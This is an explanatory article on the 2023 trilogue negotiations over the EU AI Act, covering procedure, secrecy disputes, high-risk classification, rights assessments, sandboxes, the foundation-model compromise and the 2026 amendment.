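# The 2023 trilogue negotiations on the EU AI Act

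## What were the AI Act trilogues, and where did each side start?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, with rules that varied by level of risk. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It allowed high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, only if they met requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. People had to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or looking at a fabricated image, and most other systems faced no new duties. The Commission can propose such a law, but only the two co-legislators can pass it: the European Parliament, whose members citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the 27 member states sit. The AI Act trilogues were five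 political meetings that negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission held between 14 June and 8 December 2023 to agree on one text.

### How a trilogue works

A trilogue is an informal meeting of Parliament, the Council and the Commission about a proposed law. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. They provide for up to three formal readings, by the end of which Parliament and the Council must adopt identical text. According to *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, the institutions began holding three-way meetings in the early 1990s to speed up this process, and only later wrote rules for them. Trilogues have since become usual practice. In the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, Parliament and the Council adopted 86% of proposals at first reading. Parliament counted 973 trilogue meetings in that term, covering 297 of the 415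 files, or just over three for each file that had any.

Because the meeting is informal, its outcome is not binding, and both Parliament and the Council must vote on the provisional agreement the negotiators reach. In Parliament, the responsible committees approve or reject it in a single vote before it goes to the full house (the plenary). Members may still table amendments in plenary, but they seldom do, because any that passed would force a new negotiation with the Council. In practice, the negotiators settle the wording in the trilogue. *The European Parliament must in principle grant access, on specific request* (2018), a press release from the General Court of the European Union on a case about trilogue papers, noted that the co-legislators mostly adopt such agreements without substantial change.

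Parliament sends a rapporteur, the member who steers a file through committee, together with "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. The AI Act had two rapporteurs because two committees shared it: Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat from the internal market committee, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal from the civil liberties committee. The government holding the Council Presidency negotiates for all 27 member states, and the Presidency passes to a new member state every six months. Sweden held it for the first trilogue and Spain from 1 July, so Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, did most of the Council's bargaining. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, represented the Commission. Staff of the three institutions did most of the drafting in technical meetings, where they prepared compromises for the politicians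 to confirm or decide on.

Formally, the Commission is a mediator with no vote. A 2007 joint declaration gives it the job of reconciling the two sides. But Del Monte cites an expert who argued in 2020 that the Commission often acts as a committed negotiator and defends its own draft, which it can withdraw in exceptional circumstances.

Parliament and the Council could also fall back on the Commission's 2021 proposal when they disagreed. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish Presidency wrote on 24 November to prepare for the last trilogue, contains an example. The two institutions disagreed about high-risk systems that authorities might need to use urgently, before anyone had checked that they met the Act's requirements. Parliament wanted a judge to authorise such exceptions when the reason was public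 security, and the Council refused. The Presidency suggested restoring three paragraphs of the 2021 proposal that the Council had deleted, under which the Commission would have supervised these authorisations.

### The four-column document

Negotiators work from a table called the four-column document. The first three columns hold the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate and the Council's mandate, and the fourth holds the draft agreement. Each provision has a numbered row. Row 225, shown below, covers the risk management that Article 9(2) requires of providers of high-risk systems. It comes from an earlier Presidency note with the same title, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 25 September.

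| Column | Wording in row 225 |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal | Risk management "shall consist of a continuous iterative process", with "regular systematic updating" |
| Parliament mandate | The same process, with regular "review and updating" and a duty to document significant decisions |
| Council mandate | To "be understood as" such a process, "planned and run" over the system's whole life, with "regular systematic updating" |
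| Draft agreement (green) | The Council's wording, with "review" added from Parliament's and no duty to document decisions |

Green meant that staff on both sides had provisionally agreed on the row. Yellow meant the same, subject to final checks by Parliament. Red rows had to wait for the politicians, because they depended on larger disputes such as the bans or the rules for foundation models (models able to do many different tasks).

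The rows just below record a series of small trades. In row 226, Parliament wanted providers to look for risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment as well as to health, safety and fundamental rights. Staff copied this list into the draft agreement but left it in square brackets, and the row stayed yellow. Row 229a, which was green, adopted the Council's sentence limiting the risks covered to those a provider could reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. By late November, staff had marked all outstanding articles green for confirmation or red for decision, and the Presidency had added a fifth column for its own compromise proposals.

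Article and annex numbers in these drafts often differ from those in the final law. Article 9 kept its number, but the fundamental rights impact assessment moved from Article 29a in the 2023 drafts to Article 27. In this assessment, an organisation using a high-risk system checks how it is likely to affect people's rights. The list of product-safety laws was Annex II in the drafts and is Annex I in the adopted Act and in a Presidency note from the Council of the EU (2026) on later amendments.

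### How the Presidency obtained room to bargain

The Presidency may offer only what the other governments have authorised, and it had to go back to them repeatedly. Between 12 and 20 September, for example, Spanish officials took their compromise drafts through a working party of national experts on telecommunications and the information society. They then sent a note to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, ahead of its meeting on 29 September. The note listed provisions that staff had already agreed with Parliament and that, in the Presidency's view, fell within the existing mandate. It also set out the topics on which Spain wanted to go beyond that mandate. For each topic, the Presidency described a possible compromise and asked whether delegations would show "flexibility". If enough of them did, it returned to the trilogue with a revised mandate.

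In one request, the Presidency asked the ambassadors to give up two exemptions for micro and small enterprises in the Council's list of high-risk uses. The exemptions covered firms that used AI to score people's credit, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The Presidency reasoned that a harmful system would affect people's rights in the same way whatever the size of the firm. Coreper had already revised the mandate in July, September and October. By the end of November the Presidency was asking for more changes, with six numbered questions and a second batch to follow two days later.

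The Council adopts laws of this type by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population between them can block a law. Spain could therefore proceed without the support of one government, but it could not ignore several large ones at once.

### The two opening positions

The Council settled its position first. On 6 December 2022 ministers unanimously adopted a negotiating mandate, or "general approach" (Council of the EU, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022*, 2022). Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic had chaired the preparatory work in turn. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considered the result friendlier to business than the Commission's proposal, citing a slightly narrower definition of AI and an additional test before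 a system counted as high-risk (*Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act*, 2022). The general approach included clauses on general-purpose AI, but governments had drafted them before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which happened six days before the ministers met. The clauses left most of the detail to a later decision by the Commission.

Parliament took six months longer and wrote much of its text while ChatGPT was in the news. In May 2023 its two lead committees adopted a draft mandate by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*, highlighted "tailor-made regimes" for general-purpose AI and for "foundation models like GPT". The plenary approved the mandate on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy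 specialists. The first trilogue began that evening.

The entries on bans in the table below draw on the Presidency's November summary and the list in the Benton Institute's *European Parliament takes steps towards regulation of artificial intelligence*. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces, either live or from recordings.

| Dispute | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
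|---|---|---|
| High-risk classification | Uses on the Act's list are high-risk, unless the system's output is purely accessory to a decision | Uses on the list are high-risk only if they pose a significant risk of harm; providers who think theirs do not must notify an authority |
| Rights assessments | None | Required of organisations before they put a high-risk system into use |
| Foundation models | Some high-risk requirements for general-purpose systems, with details to follow | Direct duties for every provider of a foundation model |
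| Biometric identification | Ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions | Ban on all live use in public places, without exceptions; use on recordings only for serious crime and with a judge's approval |
| Other bans | Close to the Commission's short list | Adds predictive policing, untargeted scraping of facial images, categorising people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition in policing, border control, work and education |
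| National security | Excluded from the Act in express terms, along with defence and the military | Only exclusively military systems excluded |

The two sides were closer on the first line, high-risk classification, than they look. Under the Commission's proposal, every use on the list was automatically high-risk. Both co-legislators wanted to exempt harmless systems but disagreed about how to identify them. On the other five lines, Parliament wanted more regulation than the Council did, and the disputes were connected. The Presidency told the ambassadors in November that rights assessments were "closely linked" to the bans and to the exceptions for law enforcement, so a side could concede on one issue in exchange for keeping its position on another.

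### The dispute over secrecy

The Council marked both notes LIMITE, its label for internal papers. Campaigners see such secrecy as a flaw in the whole trilogue system. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, calls the negotiations "notoriously opaque" in its *Briefing on transparency in trilogues*. It says the public sees the opening positions and the result, but little in between except oral updates to a parliamentary committee.

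The AI Act mostly fits that description. On 19 July 2023, the day after the second trilogue, Parliament registered a request from Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, for the latest four-column document. *Trilogue AI Act* (Vranken, 2023) shows that Parliament referred him to a version already on its website, dated 23 June, before the negotiators had settled any provisions at political level. In January 2024, after the deal was reached but before either co-legislator had voted on it, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi published a leaked copy of the completed table, which ran to 892 pages (IAPP, *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*). The Presidency's notes are now on the Council's website.

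Defenders of secrecy argue that negotiators cannot bargain if their instructions are public. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, has accepted much of this argument. In *Ombudsman calls for more trilogues transparency* (2016), which followed a first inquiry, she called for the publication of dates, agendas and opening positions, but also wanted legislators to keep the political space they need to reach agreement. Her *Decision on the Council of the EU’s refusal* (October 2021), in a case on car emissions, distinguishes tables that the institutions have shared with one another from tables that record the Council's private strategy. Under the decision, the public should have the shared tables while talks are under way, but the Council may withhold its strategy until the negotiators have reached a compromise on the point concerned.

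The November note shows why the strategy is worth keeping secret. In it, the Presidency told the ambassadors that some form of rights assessment was "absolutely necessary" for an overall deal. If Benifei and Tudorache had read this before the final trilogue, they would have known that they had already won the principle and could press for more on the details. But the note also contains many pages of green rows that Parliament's staff had themselves agreed. Those rows did not qualify for secrecy under the Ombudsman's test, yet the Council's label covered them too.

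EU judges have been stricter about disclosure than the Council would like. In the 2018 case, the General Court of the European Union held that Parliament must in principle release trilogue tables on request, even during negotiations, unless it can show a specific and foreseeable harm to its decision-making. The same court held in *Emilio De Capitani v Council of the European Union* (2025) that the political sensitivity of a negotiation does not by itself justify a refusal. Practice has lagged behind the case law. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Parliament, the Council of the European Union*, which closed an inquiry into three other laws in December 2024, records that the Council released 325 documents in full and 47 in part, and refused 46. The Ombudsman nevertheless found that the Council and the Commission still relied on general arguments about outside pressure and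 delicate talks that the courts had repeatedly rejected. Citizens who want to influence a law need to see the draft before the deal is made. De Capitani, the former Parliament official who brought both court cases, still has to request the tables. His correspondence with Parliament (De Capitani, 2026) includes his 27th request for trilogue documents since March 2023.

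## In what order were the disputes taken up?

The negotiators started with the articles they disagreed on least and approved most of these in July and early October 2023. On 24 October they agreed how to decide which systems are high-risk. They left twelve topics for December, including foundation models and police use of AI. The table below follows the Presidency's notes. Each note counts technical meetings only up to its own date, so staff may have met again before the politicians met.

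| Trilogue | Technical meetings since the last one | Topics for political decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | – | Opening statements | Staff receive a broad mandate to work on the whole text |
| 18 July | 2 | Support for innovation; fundamental rights impact assessments | Agreement on most of the innovation chapter |
| 2–3 October | 10 | High-risk classification; list of high-risk uses; subject matter and scope | No agreement on any of the three |
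| 24 October | 4 | High-risk classification; list of high-risk uses; real-world testing | Agreement on the classification mechanism |

### From June to October

The first trilogue, the only one under the Swedish presidency, formally opened the negotiations. A Council of the EU note of 10 July lists the articles that staff had prepared for the second: the duties of companies that provide or use high-risk systems, the rules for the bodies that certify them, and the provisions on technical standards. Spain also wanted a political agreement on innovation and on rights assessments. It had not had time to draft compromise texts, so it asked the ambassadors to approve the main principles and planned to have staff draft the texts afterwards.

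In Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October, the politicians approved more articles but reached no conclusion on the three harder topics. Spain put two of them back on the agenda for 24 October. The third, the Act's subject matter and scope, included the dispute over national security, which Spain now grouped with the bans and the exceptions for police. The Council of the EU note of 17 October also scheduled a first exchange on that group and on foundation models. On these subjects, staff had written only "landing zones", outlines of a possible compromise without legal text.

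Coreper revised Spain's mandate before each of these meetings. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2023) for mid-July, part of Coreper's minutes, dates the first revision to 14 July. The Presidency's October note dates the second to 29 September, but its note of 24 November gives 19 September. The October note is right. Council minutes show that the ambassadors discussed the AI Act on 29 September, and they do not seem to have met on the 19th, since record 30 covers 13 and 15 September and record 31 covers 20 and 22 September. The third revision followed on 20 October. The ambassadors approved a fourth on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*.

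### Why the hardest topics came last

Many articles depended on a few large decisions. For example, staff could not finish the rules on registering high-risk systems until the politicians had decided how far to exempt the police, so they left the police exception in square brackets and agreed on the rest. Delaying these decisions also let negotiators trade concessions across linked topics. Spain could offer Parliament a rights assessment in return for concessions on policing only while both issues were open.

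The negotiators could not wait long. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* pointed out that Belgium would take over the Presidency in January 2024 and voters would elect a new Parliament that summer. Lawyers had to check and translate any agreement, and both co-legislators had to vote on it, before the old Parliament finished sitting. If the talks had failed in December, Belgium would have had a few weeks to finish them.

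This order left the least time for the most difficult texts. Staff spent ten meetings between July and late September mostly on articles that caused little trouble. Spain sent the ambassadors its compromise on foundation models in a Council of the EU note dated 28 November, three days before they were due to approve it and eight days before the final trilogue.

### High-risk classification

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a machine or a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The dispute was about the list. Under the Commission's rule, every listed use was high-risk. The rule was easy to apply, but it would have treated a program that sorts job applications into folders the same as one that ranks the applicants.

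The Council's exemption covered systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a human decision and so unlikely to cause a significant risk. The Council gave document management and translation for information as examples. The Commission would have had a year to specify further cases.

Under Parliament's version, a system's classification depended on the severity, intensity, probability and duration of its risk and on how many people it could affect. A provider who thought a system harmless would send the national authority a reasoned notification, which could be a single page, and could then put the system on the market at once. But the authority had three months to object, and a provider who had misclassified the system and put it on the market before that period ended faced a fine.

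Spain's compromise, set out in the Council of the EU note of 25 September, kept the Commission's rule as the default but allowed exceptions. Providers would decide for themselves whether their system met one of three conditions. The compromise dropped Parliament's notification procedure, so no authority would review the decision beforehand. In exchange, providers would have to document their reasoning and enter the system in an EU database, stating which condition they relied on and why. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, could check systems, order corrections and fine providers who had misclassified a system to avoid the Act's requirements.

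By then the two sides had agreed on the method and differed only over the wording of the conditions. Parliament, unusually, wanted the looser rule. The Presidency told the ambassadors that Parliament was asking for providers to have more freedom in judging their own systems. The Strasbourg trilogue did not settle the matter.

Parliament's Legal Service then discussed the classification articles in a paper dated 13 October. Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reports that the legal office criticised the exemptions. The press called the paper a legal opinion, but when the lawyer Alexander Schmalenberger asked for a copy, Parliament replied that no formal opinion existed, only an informal "non-paper", which it then published (Schmalenberger (2023), in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*). The paper did not bind the negotiators, and the leading MEPs kept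 the exemptions but revised their conditions.

A serious objection to self-assessment is that the company deciding whether a system is high-risk is the one that would pay for compliance, and authorities may learn of a mistake only after the system has harmed someone. Parliament's original procedure would have dealt with this better, because an official would have seen every claim. But it would also have required national authorities, most of which did not yet exist, to answer each notification within three months. The database is a less demanding safeguard. It gives authorities a list of exempted systems, but its value depends on whether they have the staff to check them.

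The negotiators agreed on the mechanism on 24 October. The final wording is in the Council of the European Union's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2024), the text Parliament approved on 13 March 2024. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify for this exemption, the system must meet at least one of four conditions.

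| September 2023 draft | Final Article 6(3) | Example in the Act's recitals |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task "of low complexity" | A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| Confirming or improving an accessory factor in a human assessment, without replacing the assessment | Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete | Improving the language of a drafted document |
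| None | Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Checking whether a teacher has departed from an earlier grading pattern |
| A preparatory task for an assessment | The same | Translating documents before someone assesses them |

The final conditions are somewhat looser than those in the September draft, as Parliament had wished. The first condition no longer includes low complexity, and the third is new.

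A separate rule narrows all four. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its task. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, finances, health or behaviour. Most software that scores or ranks individuals does this, so a company selling a tool that ranks job applicants can hardly claim the exemption, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The Council's 2022 text had said only that profiling should not "typically" count as accessory. Spain's September draft made that a firm rule, which remained in the final Act.

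Much still depends on how authorities interpret phrases such as "narrow procedural task". The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that date and published a draft on 19 May (*Artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Under the draft, having a person involved does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, although it may help a provider show that one of the four conditions applies (*High risk AI system guidance published*, 2026).

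### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Parliament's mandate would also have required organisations carrying out a rights assessment to hold a six-week consultation with authorities and representatives of the people affected. The Council had opposed any such duty, but from its first month chairing the Council, Spain was ready to accept a narrow one.

In July, Spain proposed that only public-sector users should carry out assessments. These users could skip anything that another legal duty already covered, such as the data protection impact assessment required by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They would check that the provider had met its own obligations and concentrate on the risks that remained. The six-week consultation would become voluntary or be dropped.

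The trilogue of 18 July did not settle the question, and Spain returned to it in November with what it called a "light version". This version would extend the duty to private companies that provide services of general interest. Organisations would send their results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form instead of holding the consultation. Spain told the ambassadors that the duty would be "relatively light and easy to comply with".

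Article 27 of the final Act closely follows the November version but extends the duty to carry out assessments beyond public bodies and private providers of public services to any organisation that uses AI to score people's credit or to set prices for life and health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong. Where a GDPR assessment already covers some of this, the new one only supplements it.

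Parliament thus secured the principle of rights assessments and their application to part of the private sector, but it lost the consultation, and most private employers were left out. A city council that uses AI to screen job applicants has to assess the software's effects on their rights, while a supermarket chain that uses the same software does not.

### Sandboxes and real-world testing

The innovation chapter was the easiest of the political topics. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. Parliament wanted every member state to have one, while the Council preferred to leave this to each government. Spain suggested a compulsory sandbox that states could set up jointly, and the final Act includes this. Parliament also wanted systems that had been through a sandbox to be presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Under the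 final text, authorities take the sandbox report into account favourably, but the company still has to prove compliance.

Testing on real people outside a sandbox took longer to settle. The Council wanted to allow it for high-risk systems that were not yet on the market, and Parliament's text had no such provision. Under the Council's mandate, a company could start if the authority had not objected within 30 days, and could continue for up to a year. In October Spain offered to require approval, which would be assumed if the authority did not respond within 45 days. Spain also cut the testing period to six months, with one possible six-month extension, and gave participants the right to have their data deleted. Police could test without consent if asking for it would defeat the test, provided the test did not harm the people concerned. In November Spain added that police must delete the data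 afterwards. The Act keeps most of this but shortens the 45 days to 30.

### The twelve topics left for December

Staff held six more technical meetings between 24 October and late November, which left twelve topics for the politicians to decide. Spain planned to take six to Coreper on 29 November:

- real-world testing
- rights assessments
- the list of prohibited practices
- exceptions for law enforcement
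- the national security exception
- urgent use of high-risk systems before anyone has checked their conformity

It kept the other six for 1 December:

- foundation models and general-purpose AI
- governance, meaning which bodies enforce the Act
- access to source code
- fines
- entry into force
- the choice between delegated and implementing acts

Four of the topics on the second list attracted little public attention. The final Act lets authorities see a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The largest fines, for prohibited practices, are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, up from €30 million or 6% in the Commission's proposal. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans apply six months after that date, the rules for general-purpose models after twelve months,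 and most of the rest after twenty-four.

The last of the four concerned who controls later changes to the rules. The Commission can adopt delegated acts unless Parliament or the Council objects. Committees of national experts supervise implementing acts, which gives governments more influence. Six provisions were in dispute. Spain preferred implementing acts but asked the ambassadors where they could compromise. The result was a mix of the two. For example, the Commission uses delegated acts to change the conditions for the high-risk exemption and implementing acts to set detailed rules for sandboxes.

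### The 2026 amendment

Some of the staggered dates later changed. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The co-legislators held their first trilogue about the proposal on 26 March 2026 and failed to agree at the second, on 28 April. A Council of the EU note written two days later lists five topics still open, including the date by which each member state must have a sandbox. None of the five concerned the exemption in Article 6(3) or the registration of exempted systems.

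Parliament and the governments had partly swapped positions since 2023. Parliament now wanted to move some or all of the product-safety laws to a part of Annex I where the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly, and almost all the governments opposed this. The negotiators agreed on 7 May, and Parliament voted for the amendment on 16 June, according to Osborne Clarke.

Under the amendment, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay also covers the rights assessments, so the Act will not require any until four years after the negotiators agreed on the duty.

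## How were the rules for foundation models agreed?

Parliament and the Council settled the rules for foundation models on 7 December 2023, less than four weeks after Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting on the subject. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI models and divides them into two tiers. Every provider must respect EU copyright law and, with an exception for open-source models, document its model. Providers of the most capable models must also look for and reduce systemic risks, such as help with building weapons or the disruption of critical services.

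### Two designs

The Commission's 2021 proposal placed few requirements on companies that developed models for others to build on. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis published soon after the deal, the Commission was mainly thinking of models trained for one task. It expected companies building high-risk systems to get the information they needed from their suppliers.

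The Council's Article 4b covered general-purpose AI systems, which people can use for many purposes. If customers might use such a system for something high-risk, its provider had to meet some of the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later through implementing acts. A provider could avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms. The governments increasingly disagreed about the details, and postponing them avoided an argument. France had helped to start this work. TIME reported that in May 2022 the French Presidency proposed rules for foundation models that would apply regardless of how people used them.

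Parliament's Article 28b put duties on the developer of a foundation model before anyone had built a product on it. The developer had to look for ways the model might harm people, democratic institutions or the environment, reduce those risks with the help of independent experts, and document any it could not remove. Developers of generative models also had to disclose that content was artificial, design the model not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The law blog Inside Privacy (2023) called these duties perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

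Suppose a company trains a language model and another firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Under Article 4b, the developer would have had duties because its model was used for recruitment, and it could have avoided them by forbidding that use. Article 28b would have imposed duties on the developer whether or not anyone used the model for recruitment.

### The October tiers

Spain's paper of 17 October combined the two designs. The Council of the EU note describes three groups and puts the user numbers in square brackets because nobody had agreed to them yet. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

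| Group | How a model or system qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Can competently perform a wide range of tasks | Document the model, its training and internal red-teaming; evaluate it with standard methods; inform companies that build on it and let them test it |
| "Very capable" foundation models | Capabilities beyond the state of the art, presumed from training computation | The duties above, plus red-teaming by approved outsiders, risk assessment and mitigation, and checks by independent auditors |
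| General-purpose systems used at scale | [10,000] registered business users or [45 million] registered end users | Red-teaming by approved outsiders; risk assessment and mitigation |

Training computation was a proxy for capability, which nobody could yet measure or predict reliably. *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a draft from April 2023, had already defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold". In October, Spain gave no figure for the threshold but wanted one that matched the best models expected in 2024 or 2025. A provider whose model exceeded it would have to notify a new AI Office, and could try to show that the model was not "very capable". The Office could also classify a model below the threshold as "very capable". The final Act kept this mechanism with few changes.

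Google (2023) asked negotiators to drop the group for systems used at scale, which it thought overlapped with the rest of the Act. It considered computation, training data and user numbers unsuitable as criteria, and wanted binding rules only for systems used in high-risk applications, with a code of practice for the most advanced models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) presents such papers as evidence of a wider campaign by large technology companies against rules for foundation models. The group had been dropped by late November, but the documents do not show whether Google's paper contributed to this.

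### The November breakdown

Spain turned the outline into legal text on 5 November. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the negotiators soon disagreed about who should define the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. On 7 November, Spain added an enforcement plan that would give the Commission exclusive powers to investigate foundation models (Akin Gump, *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models*, 2023).

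Spain then lost the support of France and Germany, which asked it to withdraw the whole approach. On 10 November, Parliament's team ended a technical meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP that when he left the room he would have put the law's chances at "0% or 10%". On 15 November, Benifei suggested that the negotiators might leave foundation models out of the text and leave them to a future AI body and implementing acts, though he did not want this (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*).

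Italy joined France and Germany in circulating an informal position paper, or non-paper, on 18 November 2023. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* rejected "un-tested norms" for foundation models and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce a model card, a document giving the model's capabilities, limits and intended use, along with results of bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could check the cards, and the authority would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the breaches, the EU could introduce penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment.

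The three governments had a serious case. The Act regulates AI according to its use, and a developer cannot foresee every use of a general model, which customers might use to write advertisements or to sort asylum claims. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications rather than the technology if it wanted to compete at the top level (DailyAI). Knowledge of systemic risks, and of the tools for dealing with them, was also still evolving, as Spain acknowledged in its October paper. If the law had required tests that nobody had yet standardised, companies would have had to guess how to comply, and new European firms had less money than Google or Microsoft to spend on finding out.

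The three governments opposed tiers even though stricter rules for the largest models would have applied mainly to American companies. According to The Decoder, they feared that if only large providers had to follow a code, customers might trust smaller European providers less and take their business elsewhere.

Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were central to the dispute. The IAPP reported that France and Germany had argued that the rules would hurt companies such as Mistral. Bareis (2023) goes further in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, saying that the governments acted under pressure from both firms. The governments' wish to protect domestic companies is well documented, but Bareis offers no direct evidence that the two firms' lobbying changed the governments' position.

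Parliament reacted angrily. One of its officials called the non-paper "a declaration of war" (Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023)). AI experts told the German government in a letter on 28 November that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy (ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023)).

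Bareis's best objection is that if the law regulated only uses, thousands of small companies and public agencies would have to answer for models whose training they had never seen. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, made the same point and estimated the cost of compliance at only about 1% of a model's development cost (Hacker 2023). Bareis also said that the non-paper offered no outside check or sanctions. That claim is too strong, because the non-paper provided for a supervisory body and possible later penalties.

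A law that regulates uses of AI also misses some dangers. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware is not using a system on the Act's high-risk list, so only the developer can prevent it.

The two camps were closer on transparency. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre for foundation models, proposed a compromise that combined transparency duties for every model with stricter requirements for those with a large effect on society. The centre noted that Parliament, Spain and the three governments all wanted transparency. They still disagreed about whether the law should impose duties directly and whether the largest models needed additional duties.

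The Commission had offered its own compromise on 19 November, with tiers for general-purpose AI models and codes of practice for those with systemic risk. Staff made no progress when they met on 27 November. MEPs would accept a code if it came with binding duties on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact, but Spain said it would not go beyond codes (Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*).

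### From the November draft to the final Act

The next day Spain sent the ambassadors a text that it said contained "only very limited obligations". The table compares this Council of the EU draft with the adopted law.

| Clause | Draft of 28 November | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities | More than 10^26 FLOPs | More than 10^25 FLOPs |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | A separate ground for treating a model as a systemic risk | One factor the Commission considers when it designates a model |
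| Changes to the threshold | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |
| Duties for all models | Evaluation, documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, training summary, marking of artificial content | The same without evaluation; the duty to mark content moves to providers of AI systems |
| Extra duties for systemic-risk models | Help with codes of practice, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Evaluation and adversarial testing added; no duty to help with codes |
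| General-purpose systems open to high-risk use | Provider must meet adapted high-risk requirements | No such duty; a company that turns a general system to a high-risk purpose becomes responsible for it |
| Codes of practice | An approved code gives a presumption of conformity | Providers may rely on a code until a European standard exists; only the standard gives the presumption |
| Maximum fine for model providers | Percentage left blank | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

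The final Act imposes lighter obligations than the draft on ordinary models and heavier ones on the most capable models. Little remains of the Council's Article 4b. Agence Europe reported that the deal was close to the Commission's compromise, in which codes would complement the rules instead of replacing them (*After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out*). It later concluded that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed (Agence Europe). That is a fair judgement on foundation models, although the broad duty in Article 28b to reduce risks now applies only to the most capable ones.

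An example shows how the threshold works. Total training computation is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each performs per second, multiplied by the training time in seconds. Take 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 operations a second and run for 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days:

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.5 × 10^6) = 3 × 10^25 FLOPs

The final Act presumes that this model has high-impact capabilities because its training compute is three times the threshold. Under the November draft, its compute would have been less than a third of the threshold, which the same chips would have taken about 290 days to reach. But the draft would still have classed the model as a systemic risk if 10,000 businesses had registered to use it. A smaller model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOPs and sold to 20,000 businesses would also have been a systemic risk under the draft. Under the Act,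 it is one only if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or the Commission designates it.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the criteria, or once it knows that the model will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, according to the Act's recitals, providers should know this before training ends because they have to plan such large training runs in advance. Providers can still argue that a model that meets the criteria poses no systemic risk.

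### Who lowered the threshold?

The lower figure of 10^25 appeared between 28 November and 6 December. It is in the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, the day the last trilogue began. The document marks changes against an earlier Commission draft, so the Commission was closely involved in writing it. The negotiating papers do not record who asked for the lower figure or why.

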